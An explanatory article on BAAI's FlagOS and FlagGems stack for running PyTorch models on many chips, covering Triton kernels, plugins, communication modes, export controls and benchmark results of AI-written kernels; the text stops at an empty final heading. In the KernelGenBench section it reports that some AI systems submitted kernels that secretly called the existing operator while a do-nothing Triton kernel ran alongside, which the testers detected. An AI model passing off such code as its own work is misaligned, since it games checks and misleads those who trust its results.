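# FlagOS and FlagGems: BAAI's shared software stack for Chinese AI chips

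## Why was FlagOS built, and who is behind it?

FlagOS (众智FlagOS in Chinese) is an open-source software stack that lets AI models run on chips from many makers. It does for those chips much of what CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, does for Nvidia's own. Most of the chips it supports come from Chinese companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a research institute, leads the project. The core of FlagOS is FlagGems, a library of the basic operations that AI models perform. According to FlagOS's documentation, a developer should be able to write a model once and move it to a wide range of hardware with minimal effort.

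### What a chip needs before it can run a model

An AI model is a long series of calculations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Each standard calculation is called an operator. Examples include matrix multiplication and softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework with a built-in set of operators called ATen. A line of PyTorch code calls softmax without specifying how the hardware should compute it. A separate program, called a kernel, contains those instructions, and every make of chip needs its own.

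On an Nvidia chip, the kernel normally comes from CUDA or from code written with CUDA. It compiles to instructions for Nvidia's processors, and its author divided up the work to suit Nvidia's memory and threads. A Huawei chip has a different instruction set and memory layout, so the same PyTorch script will stop at the softmax line unless someone has written a softmax kernel for that chip. Tuning makes the problem worse, because teams that want more speed replace standard operators with their own CUDA kernels and may store the model's numbers in a format that another chip cannot handle.

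Supporting PyTorch on an AI chip takes many kernels. Meta had to supply PyTorch's operators for its own AI chip, MTIA. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) describes how the company used a language model to write the kernels automatically. The system produced working versions of 481 ATen operators, which together passed more than 20,000 tests. The researchers left the kernels' speed to later work.

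Meta's system wrote its kernels in Triton, and FlagGems uses the same language. Triton is an open-source, Python-like language and compiler that handles much of the low-level detail for the programmer. *TritonBench* (2025), a test of how well language models write Triton, includes a short kernel that adds two lists of numbers. Suppose each list has 1,000 entries and the programmer picks a block size of 256. Four copies of the program run. Each identifies its block, loads that block from both lists, adds the numbers and stores the result. The last copy ignores the 24 positions beyond the end of the lists. The Triton compiler arranges the threads itself, whereas a CUDA programmer would have to specify what each thread does.

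This makes Triton attractive for a shared library. A chipmaker can build a Triton backend, the part of the compiler that produces instructions for its chip, and then compile the same kernel source as everyone else. The FlagGems team made this case to PyTorch's developers in a proposal, *Adding Triton Backend for Aten operators*. The team accepted that engineers had already studied the standard kernels at length, and that good versions might exist in each platform's own language. But most of Nvidia's challengers lack a complete and highly optimised software stack, and the team argued that such manufacturers would save the most work.

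### The cost of separate software stacks

China has many AI chipmakers, and their software is incompatible, so an engineer who has tuned a model for one Chinese chip can reuse little of that work on the next. 中华网's *一栈贯通，智算无界！2026人工智能开放计算大会暨众智FlagOS技术大会亮点速递* (2026), a conference notice on the Chinese news portal China.com, lists programming interfaces, operator implementations and communication standards as areas in which the chips differ. Engineers use the programming interface to control the chip. The operator library holds the kernels. Communication software moves data between chips, because a large model has to be spread over many of them. Chipmakers supply their own communication libraries too, but FlagCX, the communication library built by FlagOS's developers, has a mode that works without them.

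Suppose ten models have to run on twelve makes of chip. If every pairing needs its own port, that is 10 × 12 = 120 ports. With a shared layer, each model and each chip connects to the layer once, for a total of 10 + 12 = 22 connections. Adding a thirteenth chip would take ten more ports without the layer, but only one more connection with it.

The figure of 22 somewhat understates the work that a shared layer requires. Somebody has to write and maintain the layer, and a connection may take more work than a port. All 120 pairings also still need testing, because a model that gives correct answers on one chip may not do so on another. FlagOS's own release process includes a fresh evaluation of each model on each target chip. A general-purpose kernel may also run more slowly than one that a chipmaker's engineers tuned by hand. Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how much labour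 it saves and how much speed it loses.

If a language model can write hundreds of operators for a new chip, as one did at Meta, then separate libraries take less work to build and the case for a common one is weaker. But each company would still have to tune the generated kernels and keep up with new versions of PyTorch.

### BAAI and Lin Yonghua's case for sharing

Lin Yonghua (林咏华), BAAI's vice president and chief engineer, started FlagOS. She was already speaking publicly about cross-chip software in June 2023, in a lecture that 文汇报 published as *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落* (2023). BAAI then had nearly 200 full-time researchers. Lin compared applications such as ChatGPT to the tip of an iceberg and said that BAAI's mission was to build what lay below the waterline: foundation models, data sets, evaluation tools, AI systems and support for different chips. BAAI would release all of it as open source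 and allow commercial use.

*FlagGems*, FlagOS's package description for the library, gives the project's slogan as "develop once, run anywhere". Lin made the fuller argument to reporters in October 2026, in a conversation that 高 (2026) recounts in *AI·具身会客厅|对话智源研究院副院长林咏华* for the business site Caijing. She said that a leading model developer that wanted to support several chips used to set up a separate team for each chipmaker, and that staff sometimes worked on the other company's premises. She said a small FlagOS community team could now bring one model to 12 different chips without degrading its results.

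She made a similar point about the work chipmakers face. Only Nvidia, with CUDA's long history, covers the full range of operators, and she thought other companies would struggle to maintain an open library of some 1,400 operators on their own. They also have to keep pace with PyTorch and vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. By her estimate, one or two engineers can connect a chip to the main frameworks through FlagOS in two to three weeks, after which the community handles the updates. The chip also needs a working Triton compiler, which is a larger job and isn't included in that estimate.

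Lin told 高 that companies write off AI hardware over about five years, while new models arrive every month. If a new model will not run on the chips a company already owns, those chips stand idle and the company has to buy more. Her example was running GLM-5.3-Flash, a recent Chinese language model, on Huawei's older Ascend 910B. BAAI reports that the chip's throughput roughly doubled after FlagOS optimisation. This is good evidence that better software can extend a chip's useful life, but weaker evidence for a shared stack, since Huawei's engineers could have tuned the 910B for that model themselves.

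Lin has an obvious stake in FlagOS, and she admitted that the industry has no standard way to measure the savings. She also said the main obstacle to adoption was no longer technical: many Chinese developers were used to CUDA and did not know an alternative existed. Developers may also stay with CUDA because it already works for them.

BAAI runs the project with other organisations. According to FlagOS's GitHub page, it was founded by more than ten organisations from China and abroad, including chip companies, system manufacturers and research institutions. By October 2026, Lin put the number of participating institutions at more than 100, according to 中华网's *30多国高校教师齐聚 智源研究院众智FlagOS全球AI开放计算师资发展计划第二期开班* (2026).

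The state also supports the development and use of FlagOS. Beijing's development and reform commission backed version 1.5 in 2025. The following year the city's science commission proposed to fund projects under a "FlagOS acceleration plan". The Beijing Municipal Government's *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单* lists them, including one to adapt the MiniCPM models to FlagOS and another, by a China Telecom subsidiary, to run large models on Chinese chips through FlagOS.

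### US export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to use domestic ones. On 25 March 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added BAAI to the Entity List, its register of organisations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the bureau accused BAAI and a second company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, of acquiring and trying to acquire US-origin items to support China's military modernisation. It said that the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes, but did not identify any specific model, chip or purchase.

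Under the listing, anyone who wants to export, re-export or transfer items covered by the US Export Administration Regulations to BAAI now needs a licence. These items include software and technology as well as physical goods. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", so they will normally refuse them. Several subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, which joined the list on the same day, face the stricter "policy of denial". BAAI's entry also carries a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made products. These can include chips made outside the United States if their production relied on particular US technology or equipment.

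Other organisations whose products FlagOS brings together are also on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), a press statement issued the day BAAI was listed, refers to Huawei and its chip affiliate HiSilicon as listed parties. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) added Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, in January 2025.

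None of this bars BAAI from publishing software, and the project's foreign ties have continued. Three months after the listing, PyTorch (2025) announced that FlagGems had joined the PyTorch Ecosystem, a group of outside projects that a PyTorch working group reviews and accepts. In March 2026 BAAI signed a cooperation agreement with the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation legally based in the European Union. FlagOS still supports Nvidia's chips, and the published results for version 2.2 include tests on the H100.

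BAAI chose Triton in 2023, more than a year before the listing, to make models cheaper to move between chips, so the listing can't explain why it began the work either. But because of the listing, the institute itself can no longer count on buying American hardware.

### From FlagOpen to FlagOS 2.2

FlagOS grew out of FlagOpen, a collection of open-source tools for large models that BAAI launched on 28 February 2023, during the first excitement over ChatGPT. FlagOpen covered algorithms, data, tools and evaluation, and BAAI wanted it to become the Linux of large models. *China to launch large-scale model systems amid ChatGPT boom* (Cheng, 2023) linked it to a Ministry of Science and Technology project that had been developing open-source platforms since 2021.

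In October 2023 BAAI released FlagScale, a toolkit for training large models, initially its own Aquila models. According to FlagScale's release notes, by April 2024 the team had trained a 70-billion-parameter Aquila model on a cluster that combined Nvidia chips with chips from Iluvatar, a Chinese maker, and had adapted the Aquila2 series to chips from six manufacturers.

The direct forerunner of FlagGems was FlagAttention, which BAAI released in December 2023. It had only two operators, both for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. BAAI chose the Triton language for FlagAttention because it expected Triton to cut the cost of adapting models to different chips, according to 站长之家's *智源发布FlagAttention算子集 适配多种大模型训练芯片* (2023). FlagGems extended this approach to operators in general. Its code repository dates from 21 March 2024, according to the software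 index Ecosyste.ms.

The umbrella name was still FlagOpen in June 2024, when BAAI presented FlagOpen 2.0 at its annual conference. By February 2025, BAAI was using the name FlagOS on its page for FlagRelease, a service that packages models for particular chips. BAAI describes FlagOS there as a specialised "operating system" for large models (the quotation marks are BAAI's), but it is a set of libraries, a compiler and tools that run on top of an ordinary operating system.

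By June 2025 FlagGems had more than 180 operators. BAAI announced FlagOS 2.0 on 27 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. CCTV's *AI open-source system FlagOS 2.0 released at ZGC Forum* (2026) counted 23 institutions among its developers. Lin told CCTV that AI chips were now plentiful but models could not easily move between them, and called for "a unified, open-source intermediate layer". Version 2.1 followed in June at that year's BAAI conference, according to ITBear科技资讯's *2026北京智源大会启幕* (2026).

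FlagOS 2.2 came out on 30 September 2026, and BAAI presented it at a conference in Beijing on 17 October. According to 中华网's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026), which reads like a press release, version 2.2 increased the stack's public operators from 564 to 1,454. That total covers nine libraries, including some for scientific computing, so it is not comparable with the 180 operators that FlagGems alone had in 2025. The release also added a tool that converts models to number formats a given chip can handle, and a separate compiler for ARM processors, the type found in phones and many laptops.

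## How does FlagOS run a PyTorch model on a chip without CUDA?

FlagOS leaves a model's PyTorch code as it is and changes which kernels run it. In PyTorch's example, a developer adds `import flag_gems` and `flag_gems.enable()` to the script. PyTorch then uses FlagGems' kernels for every operator the library supports and the original kernels for the rest.

### One operator call from start to finish

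When a model calls an operator such as softmax, PyTorch's dispatcher looks up the operator and device type in a table to find the kernel to run. `flag_gems.enable()` overwrites entries in that table, so the same call now goes to FlagGems.

The new entry points to a wrapper, a short Python function that takes the same inputs as the original operator. According to *Adding Triton Backend for Aten operators*, the wrapper checks the inputs, works out the shape and number format of the result, reserves memory for it and launches the Triton kernel.

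Triton normally compiles a kernel "just in time", when a program first calls it. The standard Triton compiler does this on Nvidia and AMD chips, according to FlagOS's *FlagGems Overview*. Other chips need a version of Triton adapted to them, which users can get from the chipmaker or from FlagTree, FlagOS's fork of Triton. The compiler's backend for the chip translates the kernel into a program the chip can run, and FlagGems keeps the compiled version for later calls. The chipmaker's runtime, which manages memory and starts programs, then launches the compiled program through the driver.

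Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. For many operators, FlagGems replaces only the forward calculation, and PyTorch's own backward formula still applies. Where PyTorch has no separate backward formula for an operator, FlagGems has to supply both the forward and backward calculations.

"Without CUDA" therefore applies to the operators. Each chip still needs its maker's driver and runtime, plus a version of PyTorch that recognises the chip. According to FlagOS's *Running FlagGems on Non-NVIDIA Hardware*, users have to get that version separately, often from the chipmaker, because FlagTree covers only the Triton layer. On a Huawei chip, FlagOS can replace Huawei's softmax kernel but needs Huawei's software to run the replacement. FlagGems likewise still uses Nvidia's driver on an H100.

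### A fused kernel

Among PyTorch's examples is a FlagGems kernel that combines two operators. One is GeLU, a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. The other multiplies the result by a second tensor. For each pair of numbers x and y, the kernel computes:

0.5 · x · (1 + tanh(0.79788456 · x · (1 + 0.044715 · x²))) · y

If x is 1 and y is 2, the GeLU part gives about 0.84 and the final result is about 1.68. The kernel converts x to a 32-bit number before the calculation, which reduces rounding errors.

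Combining the operators reduces memory traffic. For example, if x and y are tensors of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers, each holds about 45 million numbers, or about 90 MB at 16 bits per number. Without fusion, the GeLU kernel reads x and writes an intermediate tensor, then the multiplication kernel reads that tensor and y and writes the output. Together they move five tensors' worth of data, or 451 MB. The fused kernel reads x and y and writes the output, which is three tensors' worth, or 271 MB.

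Memory access usually takes longer than arithmetic in calculations of this kind, so the fused kernel could take up to 40% less time. The reduction is smaller if the chip's cache can hold part of the intermediate tensor.

With blocks of 1,024 numbers, the kernel runs as 44,032 program instances, one per block. The chip runs as many instances at once as it has room for.

`flag_gems.enable()` replaces operators one at a time, so a script that calls GeLU and then multiplies will still run two kernels. The model's code, or the framework that runs it, has to call the fused operator directly to get this saving.

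### Generating and tuning the kernels

For the GeLU kernel, a programmer writes only the formula. An instruction above it, `@pointwise_dynamic`, makes FlagGems generate the code that finds each number in memory, loads it and stores the result.

This code must handle different memory layouts. FlagOS's *Pointwise Dynamic Operators* uses the example of adding two tensors, each with two rows and three columns. One tensor stores its numbers row by row and the other column by column. The number in the second row and second column is at position 4 in the first tensor but position 3 in the second, counting from zero. The generated kernel calculates both positions, so FlagGems doesn't have to copy either tensor into a new layout.

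Triton makes it hard to write one kernel for tensors with any number of dimensions. FlagGems therefore generates separate versions for two dimensions, three dimensions and so on. If all the tensors have the same compact layout, it treats each one as a long list, as in the GeLU example.

A kernel's speed also depends on settings such as the block size, and the best values vary with the chip and the shape of the tensor. Triton can time several settings and keep the fastest, but it does this while the model is running, which delays the first few calls with a new shape. FlagOS's *Achieving Optimal Performance with FlagGems* describes LibTuner, a tool that saves the best settings on each device for later runs. A company serving a model can also tune kernels for the shapes it expects before users arrive. A separate component, LibEntry, finds kernels that Triton has already compiled and skips several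 steps that would slow each call.

Chipmakers can also replace the shared code. According to FlagOS's *Adding a New Backend*, each chipmaker has a folder in FlagGems for its tuning settings and its own versions of operators. Two chips running FlagGems may therefore use different code for the same operator.

The compiler also varies between chips. FlagOS keeps most FlagTree backends on Triton 3.6, but Huawei's Ascend backend uses version 3.5 and Cambricon's uses 3.2. Triton began accepting Python tuples, which are fixed sequences of values, as kernel inputs in version 3.3, so a shared kernel that uses them could fail on Cambricon's chips.

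FlagTree also adds its own extensions to the Triton language, which give programmers more control over memory and other hardware features. They come in three levels, from Lite, the most portable, to Raw, the closest to the hardware. So far Raw works only on the Nvidia and Enflame backends. A programmer who uses Raw may get a faster kernel but will need another version for other chips.

### The case for handwritten operators

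PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, already generates Triton kernels automatically, so the FlagGems team's *Adding Triton Backend for Aten operators* explains why anyone should write them by hand.

By then, PyTorch's operator list had more than 2,600 entries, about 600 more than in an earlier count. One way to reduce the work for a new chip is to break complicated operators into a small set of simple ones. The team argued that existing methods either had to compile the program before running it or were too slow in eager mode, in which PyTorch runs each operation as it reaches it. FlagGems works in eager mode because it replaces entries in the dispatcher.

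The team also thought handwritten kernels would cover more operators, because Inductor had difficulty generating some of the operators, including sorting and finding the largest values in a list.

Speed was another reason to write kernels by hand. Flash attention, for example, rearranges the attention calculation so that the chip never has to store the full table of scores. A programmer can write that into a kernel, but a compiler given only the individual steps may not produce it. Handwritten kernels are also easier to change safely, since a change to Inductor can affect many operators at once.

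The team acknowledged that Triton kernels are harder to deploy because they normally need Python while they run, and that the overhead of launching a kernel can be significant on a small tensor. FlagOS has since added an optional C++ runtime to reduce the launch overhead.

Some of FlagGems' replacements also failed when PyTorch's compiler tried to trace a model that used them, and compilation still causes problems. According to FlagOS's *vllm-plugin-FL*, LibEntry limits whole-model compilation for a recent model called HY4. A user may therefore have to give up some of the compiler's optimisations to use the shared kernels.

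### Operator counts and KernelGen

FlagOS 2.2's 1,454 operators come from nine libraries, including FlagGems. Another, FlagGems-SGLang, contains 40 operators for SGLang, a program for serving language models.

FlagOS's 1,454 operators and PyTorch's 2,600 entries are counted differently, so their ratio does not measure coverage. PyTorch lists several variants of the same operator separately, while FlagOS's total includes fused operators that are not on PyTorch's list. A chip user needs to know whether FlagOS has the operators that a model calls, in the right number format.

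AI now writes many of the new kernels, using FlagOS's tool KernelGen. According to FlagOS's *Release Notes*, the first version followed a fixed sequence in which it produced reference code, wrote a Triton kernel, tested whether the results were correct and measured the speed. A person had to fix any errors.

FlagOS 2.0 introduced AI agents that write a kernel and tests for an operator from a developer's description in ordinary language. If a test fails, the agents use the error log to revise the kernel and try again. They can then tune the kernel for a particular chip and submit it to a code repository.

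Meta's system for its MTIA chip also used a language model in a cycle of writing and testing code. According to *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, it succeeded with 84.7% of operators, and Meta ran it on both real chips and a simulator for future ones. KernelGen must generate code for several makes of chip, so a kernel that passes on one may need more work on another.

中华网 reported that KernelGen generated 765 operators in the quarter of the 2.2 release, and that 416 of them met BAAI's accuracy and speed thresholds on at least five Chinese chips. The public libraries grew by 890 operators in that release, so AI probably wrote a large share of the additions. That makes the word "handwritten" in the team's original case less accurate, but the argument about maintenance still holds because each operator has its own source code, which an engineer can change without altering a compiler.

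### Plugins for training and serving

Replacing PyTorch's operators is not enough to run a large model, because the frameworks around PyTorch often refer to CUDA directly. One example is Megatron-LM, Nvidia's framework for training large models. The FlagOS developer lxd-cumt (2025) pointed out that Megatron-LM relies on another Nvidia library, TransformerEngine, whose operators are tied to Nvidia's software.

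lxd-cumt (2026), in *FlagOS Proposal*, counted about 100 places where TransformerEngine's PyTorch code contained the word "cuda" as the name of a device, and about 165 calls to PyTorch's CUDA functions. These stop the library from working on other chips unless someone modifies it. The proposal was for TransformerEngine to use a general device name that each chip could fill in.

FlagOS handles such problems with framework plugins, which connect existing software to its libraries. The vLLM plugin lets users run the same commands on different chips. For a chip from another maker, they install vLLM without its usual device-specific code, and the plugin connects it to FlagGems and the chipmaker's software.

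For some operators, the plugin can choose between several implementations. FlagOS's *Dispatch Mechanism* gives FlagGems a priority of 150, the chipmaker's version 100 and the plain PyTorch version 50. The plugin uses the available implementation with the highest priority. If that one fails, the plugin logs a warning and tries another. Users can change the order for a single operator, or turn on a strict mode that stops at the first error.

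These priorities are fixed, and the plugin doesn't measure which implementation is fastest. If the chipmaker's version of an operator is faster, the user or the default settings for that chip have to select it.

As a result, a model can run through FlagOS without using FlagGems for its heaviest calculations. *Dispatch Mechanism* gives an example in which the default settings for Huawei's Ascend chips exclude FlagGems' matrix multiplication. The FlagOS instructions for one faster way of running a model on Ascend turn FlagGems off. Anyone testing the shared kernels therefore has to check which ones ran, and the plugin can record the FlagGems operators in use.

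For training, TransformerEngine-FL offers the same choice between FlagOS, chipmaker and PyTorch implementations. Its March 2026 release added backends for five Chinese chipmakers, including Hygon and Moore Threads, according to FlagOS's *TransformerEngine-FL Release Notes*. Another plugin, FlagOS's *PyTorch-Plugin-FL*, adds a device called "flagos" to PyTorch, so a script can use that name on Nvidia, MetaX and Ascend chips.

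FlagScale sits above these plugins and gives developers one set of commands and configuration files for training, reinforcement learning and serving. It also contained code for particular chips until version 1.0.0 in March 2026, when FlagOS moved that code into the plugins. Developers can now update support for one framework separately, or use a plugin without the rest of FlagScale.

### Moving data between chips

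When a model is spread over many chips, FlagCX carries the results between them. FlagOS describes four modes in its notes on version 0.7.0:

| Mode | Chips | How the data moves | Needs the chipmaker's communication library? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| homoRunner | One make | Through the chipmaker's library | Yes |
| hostRunner | One make or several | Through the main memory of the servers | No |
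| hybridRunner | Several makes | Through each chipmaker's library within a group of its chips, and directly over the network between groups | Yes |
| uniRunner | One make or several | Directly between the chips' memories | No |

The first mode suits an ordinary cluster with one make of chip. hostRunner works with almost any combination of chips, but it has to copy data from the chip to the server's memory and back. hybridRunner moves data between different makes of chip without that copying.

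uniRunner moves data without running a kernel on the chip, which leaves the processors free for the model. It still uses the chipmaker's runtime to manage memory. When FlagOS introduced it in version 0.7.0, it could copy data between chips but could not add up numbers from them. Many training jobs need that addition to combine the changes that different chips calculate for the same weights, so they still required one of the other modes.

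The same notes include a configuration for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight Nvidia A800 chips and eight Cambricon MLU590 chips. The Nvidia chips run the first 16 of the model's 32 layers, and the Cambricon chips run the last 16. Each group holds two copies of its half, with four layers on each chip. Most communication stays within a group, and FlagCX carries intermediate results between the groups.

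Support for clusters that mix chips from different makers is uneven. According to FlagOS's compatibility table, Huawei's communication library works between Huawei chips but not yet in mixed clusters.

### Porting DeepSeek-V4-Flash

In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. *智源 FlagOS 完成 DeepSeek V4 多芯片适配 ,AI 算力适配获新突破* (纯钧, 2026) describes three main changes FlagOS made to move the model to other chips. FlagOS replaced operators, changed how the model was split between chips and converted its weights to another number format.

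The team rewrote the model's operators in Triton, including the one that chooses which parts of the network process each token. FlagOS also listed several operators that were new for this model, including sparse attention, which compares a token with only some of the earlier ones, and multiplication of matrices of 8-bit numbers. 纯钧 reported that FlagGems covered between 90% and 100% of the operators, and other software supplied any remaining operators.

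DeepSeek had published the weights in FP4 and FP8, which use four and eight bits per number, but most of the Chinese chips in the port could not use that combination. So FlagOS converted the weights to BF16, a 16-bit format, for chips from six of the seven Chinese makers and used FP8 on Moore Threads' S5000.

The conversion made the model much larger. At two bytes per parameter, its 284 billion parameters take up about 568 GB. g667300's *DeepSeek V4 Flash REAP128 FP4* gives the size of the BF16 version as 568.7 GB. Eight 64 GB chips have only 512 GB in total, and the model also needs memory for its calculations.

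Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer across several chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash divides one step of its attention calculation into eight groups, which normally limits the split to eight chips. FlagOS gave that step its own communication group so that the rest of the model could spread across more chips. If the weights divide evenly, each of 16 chips would hold about 36 GB, leaving room for other data on 64 GB chips. With 32 chips, each would hold about 18 GB, leaving room on 32 GB chips.

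For Huawei's Ascend chips, the instructions in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* use an 8-bit version instead of BF16, which lets the model fit on one server with eight 64 GB chips. The BF16 version keeps the published weights with little or no further rounding, but it needs roughly twice as much memory. FlagOS has since added FlagOS-Compressor, its own tool for making 8-bit versions. According to 中华网, it reduced another large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from 751 GB to 382 GB.

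## How correct and how fast is shared code on different chips?

A kernel that compiles for a chip can still give wrong answers, and a correct kernel can still be slow. One successful run proves little about correctness, because a kernel may handle one tensor shape and fail on another. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested every softmax kernel on 18 cases, combining three shapes, three number formats and two choices of dimension, and counted a kernel as correct only if it passed all 18.

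Testers usually measure speed by dividing the baseline's running time by the new kernel's. A result of 1.0 means equal speed, and 0.5 means the new kernel takes twice as long. The baseline is often the native operator, which comes with the chip's own software, so a high score can mean the new kernel is good or the native one is poor.

### AI-written kernels on six platforms

KernelGenBench, released in July 2026 by BAAI, three Beijing universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, measures how well AI systems write Triton kernels. Lin is one of its authors. Each system had to write kernels for 110 of PyTorch's ATen operators, starting from scratch on each platform, with a limit of 30 minutes per operator. The 110 include the 50 operators that appeared most often in training records from 2,907 open-source models, plus a sample of 60 less common ones. The benchmark did not test FlagGems'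 own kernels or move finished kernels from one chip to another.

The named chips were Nvidia's A100, Moore Threads' MTT S5000, Hygon's BW series and Iluvatar's BI-V150. Two more platforms, A and B, stayed anonymous under commercial agreements. The code repository, FlagOS's *KernelGenBench*, also lists support for Huawei's Ascend and for MetaX, but doesn't identify A or B.

The table gives the share of the 110 operators that each system got right, followed by the average speed of the correct kernels relative to the native ATen operator in each chip's own version of PyTorch. Opus 4.6 is a model from Anthropic, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run a kernel, read the error and try again. AKO4all and AutoKernel are specialised kernel agents that focus more on speed.

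| Platform | Opus 4.6, one attempt, no agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | AKO4all with Opus 4.6 | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 39%, 0.90 | 92%, 0.86 | 91%, 1.00 | 87%, 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 44%, 0.69 | 93%, 0.80 | 88%, 1.09 | 56%, 1.01 |
| Hygon | 37%, 0.98 | 88%, 0.87 | 88%, 1.08 | 64%, 0.99 |
| Iluvatar | 38%, 0.88 | 83%, 0.83 | 80%, 1.07 | 25%, 1.01 |
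| Platform A | 46%, 0.19 | 89%, 0.18 | 84%, 0.30 | 53%, 0.82 |
| Platform B | 38%, 0.89 | 96%, 0.89 | 86%, 1.12 | 59%, 1.00 |

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced correct kernels at least 83% of the time on every platform, but on Platform A they took more than five times as long as the native ones. AutoKernel with GLM-5.0 produced fast correct kernels on Iluvatar, but its accuracy there was only 25%, compared with 87% on Nvidia.

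The speed averages are hard to compare because each agent's average excludes any difficult operators it failed on. Zang and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the 110 operators were both correct and at least 80% as fast as the native version. Claude Code met both criteria for 69% of operators on Nvidia and 12% on Platform A, where AutoKernel met them for 47%. Triton can apparently get close to native speed on Platform A for nearly half the operators, so Claude Code's 0.18 there was not due to a limit of the chip.

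That conclusion depends on AutoKernel's Triton kernels doing the computation themselves. Some AI systems wrote code that called the existing operator and added a Triton kernel that did nothing useful. On every platform, the team scanned the code for such calls and disabled the Triton kernel to see whether the output changed. A third check, which looks for Triton code in a record of what the chip ran, worked only on Nvidia.

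The team also tested the agents on harder targets on the A100. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 94% of 50 routines from cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library for matrix calculations, but its kernels averaged only 0.51 times cuBLAS's speed. For 50 specialised operators from vLLM, its kernels were correct 68% of the time and slightly faster than the originals, at 1.02 times their speed. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on 13 of the vLLM operators, including paged attention, which lets a server store the context of many conversations in separate blocks of memory. Language-model services rely on such operators, so a high score on ordinary PyTorch operators does not guarantee that a whole model will run well.

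### Why kernels failed on some chips

Some errors were unrelated to the chip. The AI systems used Triton functions that do not exist, or wrote a replacement operator that called itself endlessly. They also struggled with matrix multiplication and sorting, where separate blocks of the calculation have to work together.

Other errors came from the chips' compilers and software:

- Moore Threads' compiler rejected kernels that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers in certain loops and branches. The team found 288 records of this error. The chip's PyTorch also lacked two of the 110 operators, which counted as failures because there was nothing to check the new kernels against.
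- Hygon's compiler refused one way of storing a block of results and could not complete some kernels for cumulative sums.
- On Iluvatar, at least ten operators ran into missing mathematical functions, language features or number formats. The compiler also sometimes hung or crashed.
- Platform A had trouble translating Triton code and coordinating work while a program ran. Platform B's compiler failed on some code patterns and could not handle some large memory addresses.

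The ten operators on Iluvatar account for only a small part of AutoKernel's fall from 87% to 25%, a loss of about 68 operators. The choice of model also mattered. With GLM-5.0, Claude Code's score fell from 72% on Nvidia to 37% on Iluvatar, but with MiniMax M-2.5, another Chinese model, it scored 69% on both chips.

Working around such problems takes extra tokens and time. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used 84 million tokens and nine hours on Nvidia. The other platforms needed 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens and 1.67 to 2 times as much time. Platform A needed the most of both, at 173 million tokens and 18 hours. AutoKernel with GLM-5.0 used 1.18 million tokens for each correct operator on Nvidia and 5.39 million on Iluvatar.

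Most of the agents ran only once per operator, so the team treated differences of less than five percentage points with caution. Newer models may do better. But the compiler failures matter for FlagGems even when people write the kernels, because a programmer who mixes integer sizes will get the same error on Moore Threads' chip. The tests used Moore Threads', Hygon's and Iluvatar's own builds of Triton 3.0 or 3.1. Most FlagTree backends use a newer version, which may have removed some of the gaps.

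### BAAI's figures for FlagOS operators

When FlagGems joined the PyTorch Ecosystem in June 2025, PyTorch's announcement compared the speed of FlagGems kernels with that of PyTorch's native operators. Many of the 180 or so kernels ran about as fast as the native versions, and some, including softmax and layer normalisation, ran faster. The announcement did not name the chip used.

For version 2.2, 中华网 reported an overall gain of 27% in operator speed across more than a thousand operators and ten makes of chip, but did not give the baseline. If BAAI compared the new kernels with those in version 2.1, a kernel that used to run at 0.60 of native speed would now run at about 0.76, still slower than the chipmaker's own. If BAAI compared them with the native operators, the shared kernels would be 27% faster on average. Without the baseline, we can't tell from this figure whether shared code is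 slower than native code, or by how much.

BAAI's results for KernelGen have a clearer baseline. Of the 765 operators KernelGen generated, 416 (54%) gave accurate results and reached at least 80% of native speed on five or more Chinese chips, which means they took at most 25% longer than the native versions. The other 349 may still be useful on some chips, since an operator that met both thresholds on only four chips would not have been counted.

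### Triton on other companies' chips

*ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming* (Wang, Tiotto and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers, compares Triton with XeTLA, a library that Intel optimised for peak performance on its GPUs. On Intel's Max 1550 GPU, Triton averaged 96% of XeTLA's speed on large matrix multiplications and 94% on ones where memory was the bottleneck. It came within about 5% of XeTLA's speed on two kinds of attention.

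Intel's team used the same block sizes for both, which makes the comparison fairer, but it had also changed the Triton compiler to suit its GPU's layout. For paged attention, it rewrote the kernel with extra instructions that standard Triton lacks. The result shows that Triton can come close to expert code when the chipmaker adapts the compiler, but it is weaker evidence that an unmodified kernel will do so.

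Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) tests three operations, including matrix multiplication, on four GPUs from two unnamed vendors. It compares handwritten Triton kernels, PyTorch's compiler and three tools that generate Triton code. Of 852 combinations of method, operation and tensor shape, 850 gave correct results. Both failures came from one tool, Helion, on very small matrices.

Speed varied far more. On one data-centre GPU, Helion's code for layer normalisation was about 60% faster than a handwritten kernel. On the other vendor's data-centre GPU, code from a different tool was 2.6 times as fast as the rest. The handwritten kernels were lightly changed versions of Triton's tutorial kernels, and Red Hat did not compare any of the code with the vendors' own libraries. The tests still show that a correct Triton kernel can run much slower than it could if nobody tunes it for the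 chip.

### Whole models: accuracy and speed

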